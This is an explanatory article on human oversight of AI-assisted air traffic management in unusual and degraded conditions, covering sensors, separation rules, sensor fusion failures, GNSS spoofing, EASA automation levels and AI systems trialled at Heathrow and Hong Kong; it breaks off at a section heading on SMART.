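# Human oversight of AI-assisted air traffic management in unusual or degraded conditions

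## Air traffic control, its sensors and the role of AI

Air traffic management is the ground-based work of organising aircraft in flight and at airports. In its best-known part, air traffic control, controllers instruct individual aircraft to keep them apart. Another part, flow management, adjusts routes and departure times hours or days ahead so that no stretch of airspace receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. Engineers are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to both. Some AI systems merge sensor data into a picture of the traffic or warn of hazards, while others plan flows or propose instructions. A few issue instructions themselves, in simulators.

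A human controller is still responsible for the result. Human oversight is the controller's ability to understand, monitor, correct, override and, if necessary, replace the automated function. This ability is rarely tested on an ordinary day with working equipment, but it matters when an engine ingests birds or the positions on the screen are wrong.

### One flight, about 16 controllers

About 16 controllers handle a flight from London Heathrow to New York, according to *A great relay race in the skies* (2013) by NATS, the company that provides air traffic services in UK airspace. Three of them work in the Heathrow tower. A delivery controller gives the pilot the clearance, a ground controller approves the pushback and directs the taxiing, and an air controller lines the aircraft up and clears it for take-off. At about 3,000 feet, a terminal controller some 70 miles away at Swanwick, in Hampshire,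 takes over and guides the aircraft up to 13,000 feet through the crowded airspace over London. Elsewhere this job is usually called approach control, and it covers arrivals as well as departures.

Area controllers, also called en-route controllers, take over for the climb to cruising height and the cruise. According to an area controller writing for NATS (2015), most of the world's controllers do this work. The New York flight goes from one area controller to the next, then to an Irish controller, then to the NATS centre at Prestwick, in Scotland, which handles it out to the middle of the Atlantic. From there, American controllers repeat the sequence in reverse.

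Each area controller looks after a sector, a block of airspace with its own floor, ceiling and sides. Supervisors open more sectors when traffic builds up and merge them at night, because one controller can manage only so many aircraft at once, as NATS's *Introduction to Airspace* explains. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), in its appendix on air traffic control, describes supervisors as a second layer of oversight above the sector teams, watching the overall flow and looking out for emergencies.

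The count of 16 excludes flow managers because they never speak to the pilot. *Air traffic flow management (ATFM)*, from the Bulgarian provider BULATSA, describes their task as keeping demand within the declared capacity of each sector and airport. Europe's central flow management unit belongs to EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, and plans from a year ahead to the day of operation. If a forecast is wrong, flow managers can usually hold aircraft on the ground while someone corrects it. Controllers cannot stop an aircraft in the air, so they have far less time to correct the same kind of AI error.

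### How far apart aircraft must stay

The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules permit between two aircraft. Airservices Australia's *Separation standards* says that controllers must keep aircraft apart either vertically or horizontally. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, sets the vertical minima, which SKYbrary's *Separation Standards* gives as 1,000 feet for aircraft below about 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet for those above. Reduced minima allow suitably equipped aircraft to fly with 1,000 feet of vertical separation in much of the higher airspace as well.

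Under radar, controllers usually keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. *Separation Minimums (Air Traffic Control)*, a wiki page that credits ICAO's procedures, adds that the minimum can fall to 3 miles where surveillance is good enough and, under further conditions, to 2.5 miles between aircraft on final approach close to the runway. Light aircraft behind heavy ones need extra room because of wake turbulence. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles every minute, so they would cover a 5-mile gap in about 19 seconds.

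The required spacing also depends on how well controllers can observe the traffic. Over oceans, far from any radar, pilots have long reported their position, height and next two waypoints, now mostly by satellite link, and the spacing is much larger. According to ICAO's *Performance based separation*, the Asia-Pacific and North Atlantic regions applied 30 nautical miles sideways and 30 or 50 along the track before they began to move to revised standards in 2018. In an emergency, a controller who cannot keep the normal vertical separation may temporarily halve it, and must tell the crews. The minimum that a controller or an AI model has to respect therefore varies, and it tends to change when things go wrong.

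### What each sensor measures

Primary radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives an aircraft's distance and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, but the echo does not identify the aircraft or, on most civil radars, give its height. A major advantage of primary radar is that it works without the aircraft's cooperation. Secondary radar sends a coded signal to a transponder, a radio unit on the aircraft that replies with an identity code and an altitude.

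An aircraft with automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) transmits its own position, usually taken from satellite navigation, without waiting for a signal from the ground. According to AirportFYI's *Aviation 101*, ADS-B updates once a second, while radar updates every 4 to 12 seconds and has an error of 100 to 300 metres at long range. In the 12 seconds between sweeps of a slow radar, the head-on pair above would close by more than 3 miles.

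Multilateration also uses transponder signals, but it computes the aircraft's position from tiny differences in when a signal reaches several ground stations. It works on the airport surface and at low altitude, where radar often performs poorly. Unlike ADS-B alone, it provides a position that does not depend on the aircraft's own navigation.

Cameras record what a controller would see from the tower window. London City Airport put 14 of them on a 50-metre mast and sent the video to Swanwick, as BTNews (2019) reported during the tests. Cameras need no equipment on the aircraft, but fog blocks their view much as it blocks a person's. Weather radar measures the radio energy that rain and hail reflect, and modern sets also measure how fast the drops move towards or away from the antenna. It misses most turbulence in clear air.

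Secondary radar, ADS-B and multilateration all rely on a working transmitter aboard the aircraft, so if it fails, all three can lose the aircraft at once, even though they look like independent sensors.

Software combines the reports into one estimate of each aircraft's position, a step known as sensor fusion. Controllers work from the resulting traffic picture, a display of aircraft positions, identities and predicted movements. The same computers process radar tracks, flight plans and weather to raise conflict alerts, as IEEE's reference page *Air Traffic Control* describes. Such an alert is a safety net, an automatic warning of imminent danger that normal control has failed to prevent.

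Aircraft carry their own safety net, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots directly to climb or descend. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, calls it safe but prone to false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s, when engineers designed it. Safety nets are a poor substitute for oversight because they act only seconds before a possible collision, and people who hear many false alarms have reason to hesitate at a true one.

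### Perceive, predict, recommend, act

AI can do four jobs in air traffic control, and a single product may do several of them. It can perceive, for example by recognising in a video feed that an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. It can predict how steeply a departing aircraft will climb, or which sector will be overloaded at noon. It can recommend a heading that resolves a conflict. And it can act, which means sending the instruction to the pilot. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, makes almost the same distinctions between acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and European regulators still build on it.

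The AI's job determines what a controller can check. If it recommends an action, a controller with time to think can compare the recommendation with the traffic. If it makes a wrong prediction, the controller can see the error when the aircraft does something else, perhaps minutes later. Errors of perception are harder to notice. If the software drops an aircraft from the picture, nothing on the display looks wrong, and only a radio call, another sensor or a look out of the window will reveal the gap. If the AI issues instructions itself, a wrong one may reach the cockpit before anyone objects. AI agents already do this job, at least in simulators, where *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) assesses them on competencies such as issuing clearances that resolve conflicts.

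### The European levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they leave to the user, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines six sublevels, from 1A to 3B. The scale now also has a Level 0 for AI with no direct user, which EASA (2026) describes in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators.

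| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the user | Hypothetical air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background, without any link to a decision | The system plays no part in decisions | A model compares recorded radar and ADS-B tracks overnight and logs the differences |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports the user in taking in or analysing information | Full | The display shows a predicted climb path |
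| 1B: human assistance | Supports the user's decision | Full | The system offers two headings; the controller picks one and tells the pilot |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions under the user's direction; the user can check every decision | Full | The controller accepts a heading and the system sends it to the cockpit as a text message |
| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself; the user can still intervene in each action | Partial | The system sets speeds for a stream of arrivals, and the controller can take back any aircraft |
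| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user overrides for safety after an alert | Limited, upon alerting | The system runs a quiet night sector and a remote controller steps in after an alarm |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | The system keeps small drones apart at low height with nobody on watch |

Guidance for Level 3 is still a proposal. EASA (2026) says it covers operations in which the user is remote or absent, and invited comments until August 2026.

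A system's level describes the division of authority its designers intended, not how dangerous the system is. EASA grades criticality on a separate scale, and a 1A system that hides an aircraft could do more harm than a 2A system that sends out routine frequency changes. The organisation applying for approval classifies its own system, with reasons, at the highest level that any of the system's functions reaches. That level stays fixed even if the controller switches off half the functions in a degraded mode. It does not show whether a tired controller with 15 aircraft and a failed data feed can exercise the intended authority. EASA acknowledges in its 2026 paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, which includes training, alerting, override and recovery.

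### Unusual situations and degraded modes

Unusual situations and degraded modes pose quite different problems for human oversight. An unusual situation is a rare event in the traffic or the environment while the ground equipment is working. A degraded mode is operation that continues while some equipment, data or staff are missing or unreliable. Traffic flow planners have good reason to treat the two alike, and EUROCONTROL's *All together now 2.0*, a guide for the summer of 2021, lists weather, technical incidents and unavailable controllers together as causes of delay.

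Suppose an airliner hits a flock of geese at 2,500 feet and loses most of its thrust. The sensors still work and the traffic display is accurate, but the aircraft can no longer climb and may not reach a runway. A model trained on years of normal departures may keep predicting a climb and propose instructions based on that prediction. The controller will probably notice the error, because the pilot declares an emergency and the displayed altitude is falling. It is harder to discard the model's plan and make a new one, with very little time, for this aircraft and any others in its way.

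Interference with satellite navigation could shift the ADS-B positions of several aircraft by a few miles on a calm afternoon, when traffic is ordinary and no pilot has reported a problem. The AI's predictions would follow smoothly from the false positions, and its advice would look as sensible as it did the day before. The error would be hard to notice, because a controller checking the advice against the display would see the same false positions. Once controllers knew they could not trust their surveillance, they might have to increase the spacing between aircraft already in the air.

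Unusual and degraded conditions can also occur together, and sometimes one causes the other. An aircraft that loses electrical power is already an emergency. If its transponder also stops, the aircraft disappears from secondary radar, ADS-B and multilateration at once, and the controller sees at best an unidentified primary radar echo with no height. Severe storms can combine the two on a larger scale by scattering traffic off its normal routes and knocking out a radar or a communication link. EASA's concept paper also asks developers to plan for a case that belongs to both categories, in which the AI itself does not perform as expected.

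The *Automation roadmap* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, has people concentrate on the tasks and situations too complex for automation. This leaves the rarest and worst cases to people who, if machines do the routine work, will have had less practice and may not have been following the traffic closely. Human factors researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor quoted by Scientific American, says people who depend on automation become less vigilant. Whether this is a decisive objection to the plan depends on how much warning controllers get and what they still have to work with once the AI is unavailable.

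Evidence on how well controllers can oversee AI in unusual or degraded conditions is scattered, and no single kind is sufficient. Engineering analysis can show how a bad position report spreads through the fusion software, but not how a controller will interpret the result. Systems in trial or daily use provide evidence from real traffic, which includes few emergencies. Tests of models on bird and storm data measure accuracy without involving a controller. Simulators let examiners stage rare events to grade an AI agent or observe a controller whose automated aid has just failed, although participants may well expect trouble. Accidents and outages provide evidence from real failures with real controllers and traffic, but most involve conventional automation, so their lessons apply to AI only by analogy. Hazard analyses list ways a controller's takeover could fail before one has, and regulators'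 requirements state what a provider must demonstrate but don't establish that it has done so.

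## How sensor data become one traffic picture, and how that picture fails

A controller's display shows one symbol for each aircraft, even when two radars, an ADS-B receiver and a multilateration system each report a different position for it. Software called a tracker combines these reports into one symbol. When a sensor fails or sends false data, the tracker's calculations largely determine whether the controller sees a gap, a warning or an ordinary-looking symbol in the wrong place.

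### From sensor report to symbol

The first step is detection. A radar antenna picks up noise and echoes from hills and rain along with the echoes from aircraft, so the radar's processor keeps only signals above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more small aircraft but also lets through more false reports. Detection is easier with an ADS-B receiver, which only decodes a message. It is hardest with a camera, because video is just a grid of coloured dots and a neural network has to search every frame for patterns that resemble an aircraft or a vehicle.

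The tracker then matches each report to a track, its running record of one aircraft. It predicts where the aircraft should be at the time of the report and draws a zone around that point, called a gate. A report inside the gate may belong to that track. If a report falls outside every gate, the tracker may start a new track. The tracker can usually make the match using the identity code in a transponder reply or an ADS-B message. Primary radar and cameras supply no such code, so the tracker can swap or merge the tracks of two objects that come close together.

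Simple trackers predict an aircraft's position by assuming that it will keep moving much as before. Because the aircraft may turn, the tracker increases its estimate of the error with every second that passes without a report. The Kalman filter, a standard method since the 1960s, predicts both the position and its estimated error, then corrects both when a report arrives. The corrected position is a weighted average of the prediction and the report, and a more accurate report gets more weight.

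The display shows the result as a symbol with a label for callsign, altitude and speed. Displays commonly mark a track that has stopped receiving reports, but they rarely show the estimated position error, so a symbol accurate to 20 metres can look the same as one accurate to 500 metres.

This process uses machine learning in a few places. Neural networks detect objects in video and classify them, for example as an airliner, a fire engine or a flock of birds. Other models learn from past flights how aircraft climb and turn, and predict positions several minutes ahead, much further than the tracker needs for matching. The weighted average is usually conventional arithmetic, and it needs an error figure in metres for every input. Engineers can measure that figure for a radar, but a neural network typically produces a confidence score, which they have to convert into an error in metres by testing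 the network on sample images. The conversion is reliable only in conditions like those in the samples.

### A false position that passes the check

Suppose a radar and an ADS-B receiver both report how far east an aircraft is. The radar's position is *r*, with a standard deviation of *R*, and the ADS-B position is *a*, with a standard deviation of *A*. (About two-thirds of random errors are smaller than one standard deviation.) The usual way to combine them is to weight each report by one over the square of its standard deviation, which statisticians call inverse-variance weighting:

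fused position = (r/R² + a/A²) ÷ (1/R² + 1/A²)

fused error = 1 ÷ √(1/R² + 1/A²)

If the radar error is 100 metres and the ADS-B error is 20 metres, ADS-B gets 25 times the weight of the radar, or 96% of the total. The fused error is 19.6 metres, hardly better than ADS-B alone.

Suppose false satellite signals shift the ADS-B position by 300 metres. Many trackers check whether two reports are compatible before combining them, often by rejecting a difference of more than three standard deviations. Here the difference has a standard deviation of √(100² + 20²), or 102 metres. Ignoring random errors, a gap of 300 metres is 2.94 standard deviations, so the false report passes. It shifts the fused position by 288 metres, yet the tracker still gives the error as 19.6 metres, because the formula for the error uses only *R* and *A* and ignores the difference between the reports.

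An error of 288 metres is about 3% of a 5-mile separation minimum and would rarely matter in cruise, but it is several times the width of a runway. Surface sensors are generally more accurate than this radar, so their gates are narrower and such a shift is easier to catch.

A shift of 1,000 metres is nearly ten standard deviations and fails the check, but the check only shows that the two sensors disagree. If the ADS-B position jumped, the track's history shows that it is wrong, since no airliner moves a kilometre sideways in a second. A slow drift is more dangerous because each ADS-B report would fall inside the gate of a track that earlier false reports had already pulled off course. The tracker might eventually discard the radar as the faulty sensor. A third source that doesn't depend on satellite navigation would be needed to show which sensor is wrong.

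A tracker can also detect a false ADS-B position more reliably by averaging the differences between radar and ADS-B positions over time. Averaging ten successive differences cancels most of the random error and reduces the standard deviation to about 32 metres, so a constant shift of 300 metres is more than nine standard deviations. This takes between 40 seconds and two minutes with radars that update every 4 to 12 seconds. Averaging does not help if the radar antenna is slightly misaligned, because the radar then makes the same error on every sweep and the tracker cannot distinguish that error from a false ADS-B position.

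### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals with noise, so the aircraft's receiver can't compute a position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position. A jammed aircraft's ADS-B reports may stop or fall in quality, which software can detect easily, but a spoofed aircraft can keep reporting positions that are plausible but false.

Neither aircraft nor ground systems currently detect spoofing automatically, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers. EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 2026) describes spoofing as a greater safety risk than jamming because crews may take longer to notice it. The bulletin also warns that the effects can outlast the interference. A controller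 far from any conflict zone may therefore receive an aircraft whose reported position is still wrong.

Aircraft transmit quality figures along with their ADS-B positions, and the obvious defence is to reject positions with poor figures. In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) used 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia to test how well that would work. They first used a Kalman filter to flag reports that implied a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice that of a cruising airliner. For each flagged report, they fitted a smooth curve through the same aircraft's neighbouring positions, leaving out the suspect one. They kept the flag only if the reported position was unusually far from both the curve and the position just before it. Finally, they grouped the remaining flagged reports into events involving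 at least two aircraft.

The method found no events in most of December 2025. It then found 250 events, involving 817 aircraft, between 29 December and 31 January, while an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon in South Korea. The researchers confirmed 3,065 abnormal positions in that period, and more than 99% had quality figures that met the US minimum requirements. A tracker that relied on those figures would have accepted nearly all of these positions.

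That percentage covers only sudden jumps in position, which is what Park and colleagues looked for. They would have missed jammed aircraft that stopped sending positions and spoofed positions that drifted slowly. The notice supports the timing of the events but doesn't prove that interference caused each jump. Even so, the result is a problem for any AI system that treats the quality figures as a measure of whether positions are true. The effect can also be patchy. In one event on 5 January, 6 of the 14 aircraft crossing an area about 65 kilometres wide showed false positions. A controller would have seen a few aircraft moving oddly among others that looked normal, and might well have suspected a problem with those aircraft before suspecting interference.

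Interference has become routine in some regions. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a Zurich researcher's count of around 900 affected flights a day. According to an ICAO workshop presentation, satellite navigation accounted for 3,115 of the 7,453 reports that EUROCONTROL's voluntary incident scheme received in 2024. Such totals depend on who is counting and how. When interference struck the Netherlands for about 20 minutes in November 2026, one tracking service counted around 50 affected aircraft (IO+, *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*, 2026), while another analysis counted about 80 (UA.News, *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*, 2026). Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol had navigation problems, and all landed safely.

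According to CANSO, controllers in an unnamed region beside a conflict zone filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024 and classified 799 of them as spoofing. In 513 cases, the controller had to give headings because the crew could not navigate unaided, and in 50, the aircraft left its assigned route or altitude. In one of these 50, the crew of an airliner at 37,000 feet responded to a false terrain warning by climbing towards opposite-direction traffic 1,000 feet above. Controllers noticed because the aircraft's reported altitude changed and a safety net raised an alert. Reported altitude comes from air pressure, so the false satellite signals had not corrupted it. The traffic picture still revealed this error, but the interference was also adding to the controllers' workload.

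EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. The plan mentions work on a new ADS-B message that would let an aircraft report interference with its own receiver. That should help with jamming, but an aircraft whose receiver does not detect a counterfeit signal would not send the message.

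Comparing the position with independent evidence is more promising. CANSO describes a service by Aireon, which has ADS-B receivers on satellites. The service uses them to locate the aircraft by multilateration and compares the result with the position in the ADS-B message. CANSO also recommends software that warns the controller when an aircraft departs from its planned track. This would help controllers notice a false turn, but weather and their own instructions also take aircraft off their planned tracks, so the software would produce false alarms on the days when controllers are busiest.

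### A shared clock or network

Multilateration can be used to check ADS-B because it doesn't depend on the aircraft's own navigation, but according to CANSO, the ground stations of most multilateration systems take their common time from satellite navigation. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny difference between the stations' clocks produces a large position error. Interference that reaches both the aircraft and the ground stations could therefore corrupt both the ADS-B position and the multilateration position used to check it.

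Some radars also use satellite time to time-stamp their reports. In August 2024, all the targets in one sector of an area control centre jumped back to earlier positions for about five seconds, and two at the boundary disappeared. Engineers found that three of the five radars had lost time synchronisation. They disconnected those radars from satellite time and set their internal clocks by another reference. CANSO presents this as a case of spoofing, and it is the only one of that region's 2,653 reports in which radars were affected.

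A controller would be unlikely to miss a jump like that, but a small clock error is harder to see because it moves every symbol along its own route and leaves the pattern of traffic looking normal. An aircraft at 480 knots covers about 250 metres a second, so a radar clock that is half a second out displaces the aircraft's symbol by about 125 metres. The tracker can detect the error by comparing the radar's clock with one that doesn't use satellites, or by comparing the radar's positions with those from other radars. But a simple majority vote is risky when the radars share a time source. In the August case, if the three faulty radars had all been wrong by the same amount, they would have outvoted the two good ones.

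A shared data network creates a similar weakness. If one link carries the reports from two radars and the ADS-B receivers, its failure removes all three sources from the display at once. This loss is easy to detect because reports stop arriving. Counting one source twice is harder to detect. If two ground stations relay the same false ADS-B position and the tracker treats them as independent, the estimated error of the fused position in the earlier example falls from 19.6 to 14 metres, even though the position is no more accurate.

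### Stale data

When reports from an aircraft stop, a tracker usually keeps its symbol moving along the last known course for a while. CANSO notes that air traffic systems do this, where they can, when radar or multilateration data are lost. This prevents symbols from flickering at every missed report, but the controller may then be looking at a calculated position instead of an observed one. An aircraft at 480 knots that turned 30 degrees just after its last report would be about 4 nautical miles from its symbol a minute later.

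If each report carries the correct time of measurement, the tracker can detect old data and the display can mark the track. But old data look new when a report waits in a queue and is time-stamped only at the end. Park and colleagues had a similar problem with data from a network of volunteers' receivers, whose clocks did not always agree. Bad time stamps made normal flights appear to leap forward. The comparison with neighbouring positions removed more than 93% of the reports that the speed test had flagged. An AI system trained on such data without that step would learn many jumps that never happened.

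### Rain, fog and vehicles without transponders

Raindrops reflect radar pulses, so in heavy rain a primary radar may report aircraft that aren't there. If the processor raises its detection threshold to reduce these false reports, it may lose real aircraft. Radars filter out much of the rain by measuring how fast a target moves towards or away from the antenna. An aircraft flying across the beam has almost no speed in that direction, so the filter can remove it along with the rain. A controller would see either scattered false symbols or an unusually clean patch of screen. The radar can measure the strength of the clutter and warn that detection is poor in that area, but it can't determine whether it has lost a particular aircraft. Secondary radar is affected much less because it doesn't rely on echoes.

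Fog reduces the contrast of a camera image at a predictable rate with distance. Meteorological visibility is usually defined as the distance at which a black object seen against the horizon keeps only 5% of its contrast. At twice that distance, it keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. A camera that records 256 levels of brightness has steps of about 0.4% of its full range. If the visibility is 600 metres, a vehicle 1,200 metres away therefore barely registers in the video, and no neural network can reliably recover it from a single frame.

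A controller can see fog in the raw video, but a map of detected objects may show only an empty runway, because the neural network produces the same output for a clear runway as for a vehicle it cannot detect. Instruments beside the runway measure visibility, so software could mark the parts of the airport where the cameras are no longer reliable. Other sensors can also detect objects that the cameras miss. *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (Whitley, Lee and Philip, 2026) describes a system at Hong Kong airport that combines cameras with radar, satellite data and flight plans to provide surveillance in all weather. The article gives no detection rates for fog, so it supports the choice of sensors better than the claim that the system works in all weather.

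Many airport vehicles carry no transponder, so surface radar detects them only as unidentified echoes. When several drive close together, their echoes merge and separate, and the tracker can't determine how many vehicles there are or which is which. According to the investigators' analysis quoted by Michigan Public (2026), this happened shortly before an airliner hit a fire engine at New York's LaGuardia airport in March 2026, and the airport's surface surveillance system failed to form a high-confidence track and gave no alert.

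In such a case the controller may see symbols appear, vanish and swap places, and may hear no alarm. The software's low confidence in the track is itself a sign that something is wrong. Designers suppress the alarm when confidence is low to spare controllers false alarms, but the software could instead mark the runway as possibly occupied. Fitting vehicles with transmitters removes much of the ambiguity. The American aviation regulator recommended this in May 2025 to airports with such a system but did not require it, according to the trade site FOD News.

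### Inputs unlike the training data

A neural network can fail even when every sensor works if the scene doesn't resemble anything in its training data. Examples include an aircraft covered in firefighting foam and a runway lit by a burning hangar.

The confidence score offers less protection than it seems to. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each category it knows, raises the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total so that the final scores add up to 100%. Raw scores of 6 for "aircraft", 2 for "vehicle" and 1 for "bird" give about 98% for "aircraft". The calculation has no "none of these" category unless engineers add one. A parachute that happened to produce the same raw scores would also be classified as an aircraft with 98% confidence, and the controller would see the wrong label. Worse, the network may not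 detect the object at all, in which case there is no score to inspect.

Engineers can add a monitor that measures how far an image lies from the training data and warns the controller when the distance exceeds a threshold. As in radar detection, setting the threshold involves a compromise. Lowering it catches more unfamiliar objects, such as a parachute, but also produces more warnings about harmless images, such as an unusual sunset. Agreement with a second sensor is stronger evidence, if that sensor can detect the object and does not feed a network trained on the same kind of images.

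Errors in trajectory prediction are easier to catch. If an airliner loses thrust, for instance, simple software can measure the growing gap between its predicted and reported altitudes. But the gap alone does not show whether the situation is unlike those in the model's training data or the aircraft merely started its climb late, and waiting for more reports leaves less time to act.

### Eight arrivals after a surveillance failure

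Even when a tracker correctly flags its data as poor, someone still has to make the traffic safe. Gariel and Feron (2008), in *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations*, calculated how far arriving aircraft would have to turn if an accurate satellite-based system failed and a less accurate radar replaced it. This matters for AI because better surveillance and planning allow aircraft to fly closer together, which leaves less room when the surveillance fails.

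They modelled eight aircraft, all flying at 200 knots towards one merging point and spaced 3.5 nautical miles apart in their distance from it. Around each aircraft they drew a circle that no other aircraft's circle may touch. Before the failure the radius is 1.5 miles, so two aircraft must stay at least 3 miles apart. Afterwards the radius grows as the aircraft's position becomes less certain:

radius after *t* minutes = 1.5 + 0.29*t*, up to a limit of 2.5 nautical miles

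The growth rate assumes a heading uncertainty of 5 degrees, since 200 knots multiplied by the sine of 5 degrees is about 0.29 miles a minute. The radius reaches its limit after 3.44 minutes, when the required distance is 5 miles. Two aircraft following each other 3.5 miles apart are legally spaced at the moment of failure, but if neither turned, their circles would touch after about 52 seconds.

Gariel and Feron then used an optimisation program to choose one new heading for each aircraft, so that no circles ever touched and the total turning was as small as possible. They ran 1,650 cases with random directions of arrival. The aircraft came in almost in single file in some cases, as in current practice, and from a cone up to 60 degrees wide in others, to represent the freer routes planners were then considering.

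When every aircraft arrived within 5 degrees of the centre line, the worst case required an average turn of 10.6 degrees per aircraft. The worst case for the widest cone required 14.2 degrees, about a third more. The researchers concluded that free routes did not degrade significantly more than single file. That conclusion is generous given the one-third increase, and they offer no statistical test for it. They also compared only the worst case in each group and acknowledged irregularities in the sampling. The evidence is stronger that, under these assumptions, modest turns could keep all eight aircraft apart in either arrangement.

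Those assumptions are favourable in several ways. The failure is known the instant it happens, whereas a spoofed position might go unnoticed for minutes. All the aircraft turn at once and at the same speed, with no other traffic or bad weather in the way. The model is harsher than reality in one respect, because it is two-dimensional and aircraft cannot climb or descend to gain separation.

It also has no controllers, and Gariel and Feron caution that people may resolve conflicts differently from their program. A controller would work out the headings and then read them to the pilots one at a time. If each instruction and its readback took ten seconds, the eighth pilot would receive a heading 80 seconds after the failure, nearly half a minute after the first circles could have touched.

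## AI systems in trial and in service

Gariel and Feron simulated eight arrivals without controllers. AI systems in real use process live data and send their output to working controllers or flow managers. At airports, most of these systems detect hazards on runways and taxiways. The largest new system in flow management is SMART, an American tool that forecasts congestion and recommends routes.

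### Aimee at Heathrow and Changi

In 2025, NATS was testing a system called Aimee (Artificial Intelligence for Managing Integrated Environmental Elements) at Heathrow. NATS owns the developer, Searidge Technologies. According to Scientific American, Aimee takes in live 360-degree video of the area around the tower and transcripts of pilots' radio calls, and flags possible conflicts between aircraft to the controller. The cameras cover the whole airfield continuously, including areas the controller isn't looking at.

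The Daily Beast's *AI Air Traffic Control Systems Tested in Some of the World's Busiest* claimed that Aimee "in some cases, autonomously reroutes planes". The item briefly summarizes the Scientific American article, which contains no such claim. The closest passage in the article says that either the controller or, "someday", Aimee itself would decide to change an aircraft's course. Andy Taylor, NATS's chief solutions officer and a former controller, spoke to Scientific American only about monitoring. Searidge likewise told Whitley and colleagues that the AI platform it supplied to Hong Kong sends alerts. The Daily Beast therefore seems to have reported a future possibility as a present fact. The difference matters for oversight because software that flags conflicts belongs at Level 1 of EASA's scale, while software that rerouted aircraft by itself would be at least Level 2B.

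Scientific American also reports that digital towers could let controllers track objects hidden by cloud. An ordinary camera can't see through cloud, but one mounted near the ground can see under a low cloud that covers the top of a tall tower. Fog at ground level is a harder problem for the cameras. The radio transcripts would still arrive in fog, but speech recognition is likely to make more mistakes in an emergency, when crews may talk quickly or abandon standard phrases. The article gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates for any of these conditions.

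Aimee's cameras supplement an existing tower, so if they fail on a clear day, controllers can look out of the window instead. In fog they can't see out of the window either, so they would have to rely on surface radar and pilots' position reports, as they do without Aimee.

The evidence for Singapore's Changi airport is thinner. Scientific American reports that in tests there and at Heathrow, Aimee "helped manage ground traffic and aircraft clearance". This could mean anything from warning that a taxiway is occupied to suggesting which aircraft should move first. It is also unclear whether controllers at Changi acted on the output or only compared it with their own decisions. The article describes trials in 2025, so it cannot show whether either airport had put Aimee into regular service by the end of 2026.

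### Hong Kong's multi-sensor system

Hong Kong had an AI system in service by March 2026. The territory's Civil Aviation Department and the airport's operator use it jointly, according to Whitley and colleagues. The system uses the sensors and flight plans described earlier to label each aircraft with its flight number and mark unexpected objects, such as vehicles. If a vehicle enters the path of a landing aircraft, a warning flashes on the controller's screen.

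Controllers still decide whether an aircraft may land or take off. Wesley Yung, the department's chief air traffic control officer, described the warning as "Don't land anyone there", which sounds more like an instruction than information. When an aircraft is seconds from the runway, a controller has little time to check whether the warning is right. But sending the aircraft around for another approach is usually safe even if the runway is clear. False alarms therefore do comparatively little harm in this use of AI, as long as they are rare enough that controllers keep obeying the warnings and unnecessary go-arounds don't add much to the traffic.

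The fog and fire in the published account come from a training simulator. Staff showed a visiting reporter a foggy scene in which a virtual aircraft burned on the runway while another was about to land on it, and two more burned near the terminal. A simulator already has the exact position of every virtual object, so such a demonstration tests detection in fog only if the simulated images pass through the same neural network that processes the real video. Otherwise, it tests only the warning and the controller's response.

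Yung said the technology had greatly improved safety. He has three decades of experience and sees the system at work, but he is also responsible for it. The article gives no counts of alerts, false alarms or missed vehicles to support his judgement, and it does not explain what controllers see when a camera or radar drops out. Several kinds of sensor should make the system more robust than cameras alone, provided the display shows which ones are still contributing.

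### Remote digital towers

In a remote digital tower, cameras and other sensors replace the view from the window, and the controller may work far from the airport. London City, for example, uses 14 cameras. Supporters see such towers as a cheaper way to serve remote places and as a backup for larger airports, according to Air Traffic Technology International (2024). The idea dates from the late 1990s, but until recently only a few of these towers were operating, most of them in Europe.

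Remote towers can operate without AI because controllers can watch the video themselves, but some suppliers add it. In 2020 the Spanish company Indra announced a remote tower with vision software that reports anomalies to the controller, such as an aircraft approaching with its landing gear up. AI could help in this unusual situation because the controller may have only a small, distant image of the aircraft. Indra's announcement is evidence of what the software was designed to do, but not of how often it detects the fault at night or in rain. Researchers in the European TRUSTY project are also developing explainable AI for remote towers.

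Losing the video is more serious in a remote tower than at Heathrow, because one broken link can cut off both the controller's view and the AI's input, and there is no window to look through instead. Separate cameras and communication lines reduce this risk. A controller who has lost the picture can still talk to pilots if the radio uses a different line, but can probably handle much less traffic. Judging this fallback would require records of how long such interruptions last and how many aircraft were moving when they began.

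### What SMART does

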